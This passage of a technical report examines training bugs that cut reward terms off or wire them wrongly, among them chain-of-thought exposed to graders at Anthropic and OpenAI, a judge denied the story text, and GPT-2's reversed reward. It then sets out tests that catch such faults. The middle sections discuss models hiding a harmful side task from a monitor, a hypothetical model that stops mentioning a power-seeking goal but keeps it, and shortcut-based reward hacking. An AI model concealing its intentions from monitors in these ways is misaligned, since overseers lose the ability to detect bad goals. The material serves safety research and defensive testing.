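This line is an illustration, since neither company has published the code that failed. It would not cause an error, because a grader that reads text will accept any text. The scores would look plausible, and might become more accurate if the reasoning helped the grader spot mistakes in the answer. A penalty that has no effect on training still has a value that someone might notice rising, but a broken exclusion rule does not show up on the usual charts.

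Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task, and all four use the same forbidden shortcut and submit the same code. In two of them, the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A grader that receives only the code gives all four an 8, so GRPO makes no change. A grader that also receives the reasoning might give a 7 to the two attempts that mention the shortcut. GRPO then gives those two a weight of −1 and the others +1. The update makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut without discouraging the shortcut itself.

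### Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that a technical error let the model's reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task). These episodes came disproportionately from late in training, so less training followed that might have undone their effect. In all of them, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A grader is more likely to object to reasoning about such a topic than about an ordinary request, so each episode could have had an unusually large effect.

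Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger exposure in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. An error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also affected 7.8% of episodes in the training of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7.

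The February document mentioned only the smaller exposure, so Anthropic had probably not yet found the larger one. Anthropic's descriptions of the two errors give their extent but not how staff found them. A person who read 100 randomly chosen grader inputs would almost certainly have come across an error affecting 8% of episodes.

Anthropic reviewed its training environments, which are tasks packaged with the code that computes the reward. It looked for loopholes in the reward and for prompts that didn't match what the reward code measured. Anthropic reports that the review led to many fixes but missed some faulty environments, and that it has not measured how effective the review is. Neither check would necessarily reveal a grader that receives too much text.

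The effect of the exposure depends on how the reward code used the reasoning. Code that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same reward regardless of the reasoning. But in some cases the code included preference models, a type of reward model, and these could well penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. Anthropic does not know whether the exposure significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the exposure had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

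A result from SHADE-Arena fits that possibility. In this test, a model has to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models affected by the larger error. The February document gave other possible explanations: Opus 4.6 had learned from reasoning written by earlier Claude models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to a single cause.

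Mythos Preview also did slightly better on this test than earlier models, completing the side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of attempts with long reasoning, up from roughly zero. Anthropic interprets this as a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over what its reasoning contains.

Another experiment was more reassuring about a different risk, that a model hides useful information in its choice of words. Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its original reasoning, so it was probably not doing this. The test would not detect a model that left an embarrassing intention out of its reasoning.

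### OpenAI's graders

OpenAI found a similar error in 2026. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that some graders had access to the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. These graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores for the reward. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5% of trajectories, each a complete record of one attempt at a task. OpenAI sent Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them and added information in response to criticism.

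OpenAI discovered the exposure after it built a system that automatically detects training on reasoning and used it to scan past training runs. The affected models were already in use by then. The system can also check new runs for the same fault, which should help prevent a repeat.

### The dispute over harm

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage, and Redwood Research mostly agrees. The evidence for that conclusion came from three kinds of comparison:

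- Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't see it about as often as two graders without the reasoning agreed when their instructions differed slightly.
- A score for monitorability, which measures how well an observer can detect certain behaviour from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
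- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately rewarded or penalised particular features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried did not substantially change those features. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood Research accepts that these results rule out a large, easily measured effect, but argues that a very weak pressure might still matter in a huge training run. For example, two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of trajectories. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, OpenAI's comparison would not reliably detect it.

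A weak pressure can build up because the policy update is proportional to the reward. Suppose the reward is $r_{\text{task}} + \varepsilon c$, where $c$ is the grader's reaction to the reasoning and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The average update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{task}}\,\nabla\log\pi] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Random variation in the scores tends to cancel over many samples, but the second term keeps pushing in the same direction. If $\varepsilon$ is one ten-thousandth, training on $N$ trajectories moves the reasoning about as far as training on $N/10{,}000$ trajectories with the reaction at full strength. The reviewer acknowledges that this estimate assumes a simple policy update with small steps. GRPO could magnify the effect because its rescaling can make a tiny penalty large.

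The reviewer illustrates the concern with a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores. The grader scores those trajectories lower and ignores the reasoning in all the others. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but keeps it. The monitorability score stays the same because the rest of the reasoning has not changed.

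Redwood Research gives the share of all trajectories in this example as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the affected trajectories would contain about 150 million tokens instead of 1.5 billion. Redwood argues that the affected share of such a large run could exceed all the training in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning loses its value to monitors. That is less clear at the corrected figure, because a modest research run of 200 updates, each with 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens, uses 200 million tokens. The larger figure would be correct if the grader reacts to 1% of the trajectories instead of 0.1%, and OpenAI's comparison can't rule that out.

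OpenAI's experiments that deliberately applied pressure are the best published evidence against this argument, because most of them involved more affected samples than the real training did. Redwood Research finds them convincing for the features they covered, but notes that training might change rare statements about misaligned goals at a different speed. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the hypothetical case was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The amount of computation used in the run is also a commercial secret.

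The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure made the models suppress such statements, and says OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern about the exposure. Even if it did, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main loss would be evidence that the models have bad goals, and later models could inherit the problem by training on their outputs.

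Redwood Research also doubts that accidental grading is the main threat to informative reasoning. Rewarding a model's answers can change how it reasons, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. Models can also learn uninformative reasoning from earlier models. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of previous models, and that the oldest models in that chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

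On the public evidence, a large effect on GPT-5.4 is unlikely, but a small effect on rare statements is possible. OpenAI could check by counting such statements in many transcripts from the two versions of GPT-5.4 Instant. If 0.1% of transcripts contained one, 100,000 transcripts would contain about 100, and a drop to 50 would be easy to distinguish from chance. The effect on the Claude models is more uncertain because the exposed share was about five times as large as for GPT-5.4 Thinking and Anthropic has not reached a conclusion about the effect.

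### A judge without the story

The exposed-reasoning cases involved rewards with access to information they should have ignored, but a reward can also lack information it needs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. Its central claim was that this happened unintentionally in a standard training setup. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the setup may explain much of the effect.

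One of the paper's tasks gave the model a long story, a question about it and two possible answers. The model had to choose the correct answer and argue for it. A reward model acted as the judge, and its scores should have favoured correct answers. But the code gave the judge only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the story, the judge couldn't tell whether the argument was true. Changing the story so that the other answer became correct would not have changed the reward.

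The model in training rarely had enough information either. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the model could accept 4,096. Fluri and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o, both versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86 to 88% of cases, it did not. A model without the information it needs can still earn reward by inventing quotations and arguing well. The same fault was milder in the paper's programming task, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

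Fluri and colleagues found these faults by accident. They wanted to build on the paper, and their first runs reproduced its main result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of their answers. Fluri and colleagues then tested a model that the original team had released from before reinforcement learning. It chose B 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not known. Fluri and colleagues searched the code only after these tests, and found the shortened stories and the judge's missing input.

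A rerun of the experiment gave both the model and the judge the full story. It also used Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, instead of Llama 2, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

A further run kept the new model and the reasoning but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed judge. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But unlike in the original experiment, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, even though the judge still lacked the missing information. The older model or the different prompting must therefore have contributed to the original decline. Fluri and colleagues attribute that decline entirely to the missing information, which their own experiment doesn't support.

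The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since human judges in earlier research had not read the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues answered that those judges had other evidence, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Fluri and colleagues had little computing time for their own check, since each run took eight specialised processors about three days. They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained with only one of the paper's two judges for the story task. They do not dispute that models can learn to mislead people in other settings.

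The reward component for correct answers was inactive by this report's definition, whether the restriction was a mistake or an undisclosed choice. The paper had passed peer review, and its charts of rising reward and falling accuracy looked like the effect under study.

### The reversed reward in 2019

In 2019, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, and woke up to find that it produced only sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al.) describes the incident. A video maker who uses the pseudonym Writer later retold the story and suggested that someone had deleted a minus sign while changing the code the evening before. This detail is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the line of code.

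The effect on the objective is easier to reconstruct. Training should have maximised the reward minus the KL penalty, $r - \beta D$. According to Writer, the error inverted both the KL penalty and the total:

$$-(r + \beta D) = -r - \beta D$$

The two inversions cancelled for the KL penalty but not for the reward, so the model kept writing fluent text while learning to produce whatever people rated lowest. Human raters had been giving sexually explicit text very low scores. They kept rating samples during the run, but this only taught the reward model more about what people disliked. If the code had inverted only the total, the objective would have been $-r + \beta D$. Training would have pushed the model away from fluent text, and it would probably have produced gibberish.

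A reversed term is much easier to notice than a missing one. Suppose the original model writes explicit text 1% of the time, explicit text has a reward of −3 and all other text 0, and β is 1. By the formula for the best policy, the correct objective reduces the share of explicit text to about 0.05%. If the reward is missing, the share stays at 1%. If the reward is reversed, the share rises to about 17%, or almost 100% with a β of 0.1. A team reading a few samples would notice the reversed reward at once, but might not realise that the 1% should have been 0.05%.

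### How each failure came to light

| Failure | How far it reached | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: missing dataset | Early snapshots; repaired before release | Behavioural tests, followed by a search for the cause |
| Claude Opus 4.6: smaller exposure of reasoning | Under 0.01% of episodes | Unclear |
| Claude models: larger exposure of reasoning | At least four models; about 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | Unclear |
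| OpenAI models: exposure of reasoning | Several models; 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | An automated scan of past runs |
| Story questions: judge without the story | A published paper | Strange answers in a rerun, then reading the code |
| GPT-2: reversed reward | One night of training | The model's output |

Where it is clear how an error was discovered, the first sign was not an unusual loss or reward curve. The missing dataset and the reversed reward were noticed quickly because they changed the models' behaviour drastically. The exposed reasoning had no such obvious effect and went on to affect several models at each company. OpenAI found its error only once it had a tool designed to look for that fault.

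Chance also played a part in these discoveries. Anthropic's testers were mainly looking for deception when they noticed how readily Claude Opus 4 obeyed harmful instructions. Fluri and colleagues would have had no reason to read the paper's code closely if the trained models had split their guesses evenly between A and B.

These cases, like the counts of fixed bugs, include only failures that someone noticed and published. If omitting a dataset had made a model only slightly more compliant, Anthropic's tests might not have prompted an investigation.

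## Tests that fail when the term is missing

A short automated test could have exposed most of the faults in these cases. But a test can run the code for a safety term without checking anything that depends on the term, so a test of a safety term is worth having only if it fails when somebody removes the term.

Tests that break this rule are common in ordinary software. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) emptied the methods (named blocks of code) in 21 open-source Java projects one at a time and reran the project's tests after each change. For 2,540 of the 28,808 methods (9%), every test still passed, even though the tests ran those methods. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects.

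One of these methods copied data to two outputs. Its test checked only that the outputs were equal, so it still passed when the method was emptied and both outputs were blank. In another project, a test called a method but never checked the result. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing assertion, they discovered that one of the test's inputs was wrong.

Developers thought only 30 of 101 such methods deserved more testing. Leaving the tests as they are is reasonable for a method that formats an error message, but not for a safety penalty, because the task metrics can look as good or better when the penalty is missing.

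### An example penalty and the real program

Suppose a team wants to stop a language model from revealing the name of a private person who appears in the training text. The penalty applies wherever the name could come next and the user has not already written it. At each of these risky positions, the model may give the name a probability $p$ of up to 5% without charge:

$$R = \text{average over risky positions of } \max(0,\; p - 0.05)$$

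The coefficient λ is 2. The task loss pulls the other way, because predicting the training text includes predicting the name.

The tests replace the network with a table of logits to keep the arithmetic short. Each row is one position, and the vocabulary has four tokens, the last being the name. A row of equal logits gives every token a probability of 0.25, so the penalty at that position is 0.20 before weighting.

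Everything else should be the production program. It is tempting to copy the penalty's formula into the test file and test the copy, but the copy would keep passing after the real program had lost the term. These tests instead read the real settings file and call the function that starts a real run:

```python
def run(logits, at_risk, lam=None, **other):
    cfg = load_config("production.yaml")         # the file the real run reads
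    cfg.update(other)
    if lam is not None:
        cfg["name_penalty"] = lam                # override the same setting
    model = TableModel(logits)                   # its parameters are the logits
    trainer = build_trainer(cfg, model, seed=0)  # the real entry point
    return trainer, model, make_batch(at_risk)

def loss_and_grad(logits, at_risk, lam):
    trainer, model, batch = run(logits, at_risk, lam)
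    loss = trainer.compute_loss(batch)
    loss.backward()
    return loss.item(), model.logits.grad

def term(logits, at_risk, lam=None):             # with the term minus without
    on, grad_on = loss_and_grad(logits, at_risk, lam)
    off, grad_off = loss_and_grad(logits, at_risk, 0.0)
    return on - off, grad_on - grad_off
```

The function `term` measures how much the penalty adds to the total loss and to its gradient. It does not use the penalty's logged value, which can be correct even when the penalty has no effect. If the settings file and the program spell the coefficient's name differently, the coefficient is zero in both of the runs that `term` compares, so the measured difference is zero.

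### Two fixtures and a value worked out by hand

A fixture is a small fixed input for a test. The violating fixture breaks the rule, so the penalty must be above zero, and the compliant fixture obeys the rule, so the penalty must be exactly zero:

```python
VIOLATING = torch.zeros(1, 4, dtype=torch.float64)       # p = 0.25
COMPLIANT = torch.tensor([[.33, .33, .33, .01]],
                         dtype=torch.float64).log()      # p = 0.01

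def test_fixtures():
    assert term(VIOLATING, [True])[0] > 0.1
    assert term(COMPLIANT, [True])[0] == 0
```

The first assertion fails if the term is missing, its coefficient is zero or its sign is wrong. The second fails if somebody drops the 5% allowance. Both pass if the penalty is detached, because detaching it doesn't change its value.

A known-answer test is stricter about the value. It uses a batch with four positions, two of them risky:

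```python
def test_known_answer():
    rows = torch.cat([VIOLATING, COMPLIANT, VIOLATING, VIOLATING])
    value, _ = term(rows, [True, True, False, False])
    assert abs(value - 0.20) < 1e-9              # worked out by hand
```

The risky positions exceed the limit by 0.20 and 0, which average 0.10, and λ doubles that to 0.20. The batch is mixed so that common mistakes give different answers. Dividing by all four positions gives 0.10, ignoring the risk labels gives 0.30, adding instead of averaging gives 0.40, and applying the allowance after averaging gives 0.16. On a batch with a single risky position, all of these mistakes would give the correct 0.40.

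Somebody has to work out the expected value independently of the program. A test that used a number copied from the program's first output would only check that the output hasn't changed, and would pass even if that output was wrong. The tolerance can be tiny because 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and the calculation is short.

### The gradient of the term alone

The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p) = 0.1875$ for the name's own logit and −0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625 for each of the others. Multiplying by λ gives the penalty's gradient:

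```python
def test_gradient():
    _, grad = term(VIOLATING, [True])
    expected = torch.tensor([[-.125, -.125, -.125, .375]],
                            dtype=torch.float64)
    assert torch.allclose(grad, expected, atol=1e-9)
```

This comparison checks that the gradient exists and has the right size and direction. The gradient entry for the name is positive, so gradient descent lowers the name's logit. If the penalty is detached, the gradient is four zeros and the test fails.

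A tester can't write out the expected gradient for a real network, but can check that the gradient exists, that its length is above a minimum fraction of the task gradient's length, and that a tiny step against it lowers $R$. The minimum should be based on a measurement from a run known to be healthy. For a penalty estimated from random samples, such as the KL penalty, the tester has to average over many samples.

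A zero gradient can be normal in an untrained network. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library of automatic checks for PyTorch models. The library fails a model if a trainable parameter receives no gradient at all, but only warns if the gradient is all zeros, because many healthy networks start with some layers set to zero. A test of a safety term can avoid this ambiguity by running a few ordinary training steps before checking the gradient.

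### A check by finite differences

Another way to find a slope is to nudge a parameter up and down and see how the loss changes. The result should agree with the gradient from automatic differentiation:

```python
def test_finite_difference():
    _, grad = term(VIOLATING, [True])
    for i in range(4):
        up, down = VIOLATING.clone(), VIOLATING.clone()
        up[0, i] += 1e-6
        down[0, i] -= 1e-6
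        slope = (term(up, [True])[0] - term(down, [True])[0]) / 2e-6
        assert abs(slope - grad[0, i]) < 1e-5 + 1e-3 * abs(slope)
```

The step size and tolerances are the defaults of PyTorch's *torch.autograd.gradcheck*, which makes this comparison. The tester doesn't need to know the right gradient in advance, so the check also works on a real network, where a tester would nudge all the parameters together along a few random directions. Zhang and colleagues list nine types of silent bug, and wrong gradients are the only type for which they say a general oracle exists.

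The defaults assume 64-bit numbers. The total loss here is about 1.8, and a 32-bit number of that size can be off by 0.00000006. Dividing the difference between two such losses by 0.000002 can make the computed slope wrong by 0.06, when the true slope is 0.375. A larger step reduces the error, but switching to 64-bit numbers is more reliable. The advice in a PyTorch forum thread, *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, is to use a step of 0.001 or 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, though one user there needed 0.01.

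The fixture must also avoid the 5% limit. At exactly 5%, the slope is zero on one side and positive on the other, so the finite difference falls between the two and doesn't match a correct gradient.

The finite-difference check tests whether the computed gradient matches the slope of the penalty as coded, so it can miss errors in the penalty itself. If the penalty is missing, the slope and the gradient are both zero, and the check passes. It also passes if the penalty scores only the most likely token, because a tiny nudge doesn't change which token that is. A KL formula whose gradient is wrong on average passes too, as long as PyTorch differentiates the formula correctly.

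The finite-difference check can also fail on correct code. GRPO's loss contains a ratio that always equals 1, because a small change to a parameter changes the numerator and denominator equally. The measured slope is therefore zero, but the gradient from backpropagation is not, because backpropagation treats the denominator as a constant. The tester has to hold the denominator at its original value when measuring the slope.

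### One training step with the term on and off

None of the tests so far runs the optimiser. A differential test turns the comparison that defines an active term into code, and requires a specified difference between the two results:

```python
def name_prob(model):
    return model.logits.softmax(-1)[0, 3].item()

def after_step(lam):
    trainer, model, batch = run(VIOLATING, [True], lam)
    trainer.step(batch)
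    return name_prob(model)

def test_one_step():
    assert after_step(None) < after_step(0.0) - 0.005
```

If the next word in the training text is the name, one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the name's probability from 0.25 to 0.269 without the penalty and to 0.259 with it. The probability rises in both runs, so a test that required it to fall would reject a correct penalty. The required margin of 0.005 between the runs is about half the expected difference.

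The test catches faults that occur after the gradient is computed, such as a parameter missing from the optimiser. To catch updates lost to rounding, the logits have to be in the production number format, and they should not start near zero, where 16-bit numbers are spaced closely enough to record small updates. Adding 4 to every logit moves them away from zero without changing the probabilities. In bf16, with a learning rate of 0.01, neither run then changes any stored logit, and the test fails as it should.

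With a fresh Adam optimiser, the test fails even though the penalty works. Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each slope, and at λ = 2 the signs are the same with and without the penalty, so both runs raise the name's probability to 0.289. Raising λ to 10 for this test reverses the signs, and the probability with the penalty falls to 0.214.

The two runs must be identical except for the term. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), results can differ between software versions and between CPUs and GPUs, even with identical seeds. Both runs should therefore use the same machine, with PyTorch set to avoid operations that vary between runs. Running the "off" version twice shows how much variation remains, and the margin must be larger than that variation.

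The two runs can also draw different random numbers for dropout. This happens when the penalty uses random numbers and the program skips it when λ is zero. The updates then differ even if the penalty is detached. Switching dropout off for the test removes the problem.

With a large model, a tester may reuse one copy instead of building a new one for each run. The test must then restore everything that the first step changed, including the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random number generators. It is easy to miss something. The first versions of Gwardys's library did not restore certain stored values that PyTorch leaves out when it saves a model, and this went unnoticed until a third code review.

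### Doubling the coefficient and training on the term alone

The next two tests check whether λ controls the penalty's strength and whether the penalty can remove a violation when nothing opposes it:

```python
def test_doubling():
    _, g2 = term(VIOLATING, [True], lam=2.0)
    _, g4 = term(VIOLATING, [True], lam=4.0)
    assert torch.allclose(g4, 2 * g2)

def test_term_alone():
    trainer, model, batch = run(VIOLATING, [True], task_weight=0.0)
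    for _ in range(200):
        trainer.step(batch)
    assert name_prob(model) <= 0.05
```

Another test doubles λ and checks that the term's gradient doubles too. It fails if the program caps the coefficient, multiplies by it twice or rescales the result afterwards. In GRPO, dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can cancel most of a change in λ. The test then fails on code that works as its developers intended, but they still learn that λ doesn't set the strength of the penalty. A missing or detached penalty passes this test because its gradient is zero both before and after the change.

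With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, training on the term alone takes about 75 steps to bring the name's probability down to 5%. The limit of 200 steps allows for small changes to the program. Because this test runs the training loop for many steps, it can expose a warm-up schedule that never starts, if it runs for at least as many steps as the warm-up lasts. Tang and Munos ran a test of this kind when they trained only on a KL penalty in simulations, and the faulty formula failed it.

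Training on the term alone can't show whether the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the task loss. The one-step test showed that, at λ = 2, the task loss outweighs the penalty at the violating fixture.

The table of logits also bypasses the software that loads and labels the data, so at least one fixture should start as text. The tester writes a short conversation in the format of the real training files, runs it through the production loader and checks which positions are labeled risky. To check that a safety dataset is being used, a similar test counts the tokens from each dataset that contribute to the loss in the first few hundred batches. This test would have shown a count of zero for the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's finetuning, as long as the list of expected datasets did not come from the same settings that left it out.

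### Tolerances on real models

The exact comparisons in this suite rely on a tiny model and 64-bit numbers. On real models, the same tolerance can miss a real fault and report a false one. Gwardys deliberately mixed up the examples in a batch inside a language model called DistilBERT. The library missed this fault because it changed the outputs by only 0.0000025 at the start of training, which was below the tolerance. The library also reported a fault in a healthy image model called LowFormer, because fast, less precise arithmetic on the graphics processor changed the outputs by 0.00017 of their size.

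No single threshold separates these cases. The fast arithmetic accounted for the entire difference in LowFormer, so it is better to switch it off and use a tight tolerance. More generally, the tester needs two numbers before choosing a threshold: how much the result varies when nothing has changed, and how much it would change if the term disappeared. If the second number is not clearly larger than the first, the fixture needs a larger violation or the test needs more repetitions.

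### Swapping the reasoning

A tester can check a rule that keeps the chain of thought out of the reward by changing only the reasoning and requiring the reward to stay the same. A metamorphic test like this one changes an input in a known way and checks how the output responds, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. The doubling test is another example.

```python
CAREFUL = "I'll work through the problem one step at a time."
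CHEATING = "I can't solve this, so I'll copy the expected outputs."
```

def test_reasoning_swap():
    for env in all_environments():
        episode = sample_episode(env)
        a = production_reward(env, episode.with_reasoning(CAREFUL))
        b = production_reward(env, episode.with_reasoning(CHEATING))
        assert a == b
```

This test alone doesn't serve the design rule's purpose, because a grader that gives every answer the same score would pass, so it needs two controls. In the first, the tester deliberately gives the grader the reasoning and confirms that the scores change, which shows that the two sentences differ enough to affect them. In the second, the tester replaces a good answer with a bad one and checks that the reward falls. For information that the grader should have, such as the story in the story-question experiment, the tester instead requires the reward to change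 when a change to that information makes a different answer correct.

The tester also has to choose the right expectation for each grader. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels film reviews as positive, negative or neutral, where the label should not change when "good" becomes "excellent". The same expectation would be wrong for a program that rates enthusiasm out of ten.

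*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) presents a system that automatically writes such tests for language models that act as graders. It accepts a test only if the expectation suits what the grader is supposed to measure, the edited text contains the intended change, and the expectation holds for that text. For a reasoning swap, the second condition requires the answer to be identical in both versions, because some models write part of their reasoning in the answer, and a grader can correctly respond to that.

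Their system also writes tests in which the score should change. One takes a neutral sentence about a neighbourhood programme and adds that any material for the local association should be "in very large print, with pictures". Because the addition is insulting, though it contains no swear words, a toxicity grader fails the test if it scores the longer text lower by more than a small allowance for noise. A safety component that only reacted to swear words could pass by giving both texts the same score, so the team would have to require a higher score for the longer text to catch it.

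### Graders that give different scores each time

The assertion `a == b` works when the reward comes from ordinary code, but a language model may score the same text differently on each call. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the most common verdict for that task. About three in ten tasks never produced a disagreement, and one reached 56%. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied between calls, so a grader should be more consistent when the answers differ more clearly and their order is fixed.

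Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero reduces the variation between repeated runs but does not always remove it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 law-exam answers three times each at temperature zero. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeats, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

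Repetition is one remedy. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the verdict from 50 calls with 95% probability. For numerical scores, the tester can average the difference between the two versions over many episodes. Suppose repeated scores of one text have a standard deviation of 0.5 points out of ten. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and its average over $n$ episodes has a standard error of $0.71/\sqrt{n}$. If the test fails when the average is more than three standard errors from zero, it needs about 11 episodes to detect a shift of one point with 95% probability, and about 1,080 to detect a shift of 0.1 points.

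An average can hide the grader's reaction to the reasoning when the grader reacts in only a few episodes, or raises some scores and lowers others. Redwood Research suggests reporting the average difference between rewards with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This shows how large the effect is compared with everything else that influences the reward. But positive and negative reactions can still cancel, so the tester should also look at the individual differences.

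A simpler test avoids the noise in the grader's scores. The tester puts an unusual string such as "zebra-4821" in the reasoning, records the exact text that the grader receives and searches it for the string. One call per environment is enough. The search would miss reasoning that reached the grader as a summary, or that affected the reward through its length. A reasoning swap could detect both.

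### How many samples an audit needs

People can also look for exposed reasoning by reading a random sample of grader inputs. If a fault affects a fraction $f$ of episodes, a sample of $n$ contains at least one affected episode with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For the 8% of episodes that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, 100 samples give $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. Even 36 samples would be enough for 95%. But the chance falls quickly for rarer faults:

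| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

When a fault affects a small share $f$ of episodes, a reader needs about $3/f$ samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected episode. The formula assumes that the reader recognises every affected episode. If the reader spots only half of them, an 8% fault is as hard to detect as a 4% fault would otherwise be, but 100 samples still reveal it with 98% probability. The reader also has to know that the grader's input should not include the reasoning, because an input that includes it looks sensible.

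Purely random sampling is an inefficient way to find this kind of fault. Anthropic found the 8% exposure in only three areas of its training tasks, which suggests that the fault lay in the code for particular environments. If a fault affects every episode in an environment, one sample from that environment is enough to reveal it, however rarely the environment appears in training. If it affects half of the episodes, five samples have a 97% chance of including an affected one. An audit should therefore take a few samples from every environment, and repeat this whenever the reward code changes.

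This audit might not have found the smaller exposure in Claude Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. If the affected requests had their own environment, a few samples from it would have been enough, but if they were rare cases within a large environment, the audit would have needed tens of thousands of samples. Checking that many has to be automated, for example with a program that searches each grader input for long passages copied from the reasoning.

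### Breaking the term on purpose

A team can check its tests against the design rule by mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the code and seeing which tests fail. Each broken version is called a mutant. The table shows the results of seven mutations to the example penalty, using plain gradient descent and the test suite above.

| Deliberate fault | Tests that fail | Tests that still pass |
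|---|---|---|
| Delete the term | Fixtures, known answer, gradient, one step, term alone | Finite difference, doubling |
| Set λ to zero inside the program | Fixtures, known answer, gradient, one step, term alone | Finite difference, doubling |
| Detach the term | Gradient, finite difference, one step, term alone | Fixtures, known answer, doubling |
| Flip its sign | Fixtures, known answer, gradient, one step, term alone | Finite difference, doubling |
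| Average over all positions | Known answer | The other six |
| Leave the logits out of the optimiser | One step, term alone | The other five |
| Cap λ at 2 | Doubling | The other six |

The doubling test passes when the term is missing because the gradient is then zero, and twice zero is still zero. Also requiring the gradient to be above 0.1 would fix this. The finite-difference check adds nothing on this tiny model, because it detects only the detached term, which the hand-worked gradient also detects. On a real network, it may be the only accurate check of the gradient that a team has.

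The suite needs more variety to catch the last three mutations than to catch the first four, which are easy to detect. For example, only the mixed batch would reveal that ordinary positions were diluting the penalty. A team that tried only the first four mutations might conclude that three or four tests were enough.

Each mutant should contain one change, so that a failure has a clear cause. The tests also have to pass on the original program first. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) requires a test to pass twice on the original code before its failure on a mutant counts. Gwardys includes mutants that change nothing as a control. The library raised a relevant warning or failure on 32 of 101 such mutants, but it also raised nearly all of these alarms on the unchanged models. When Gwardys counted only alarms absent from the healthy model, no failures remained.

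Deleting the whole term is the best mutation to start with. According to *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), removing whole methods produces far fewer mutants than changing individual instructions, though it finds fewer subtle weaknesses. It can also expose a gap in the tests that small changes miss. In one project, Vera-Pérez and colleagues applied 69 small changes to a method, and the tests detected all of them because each made the program crash. When they removed the method's entire body, the program didn't crash and every test passed.

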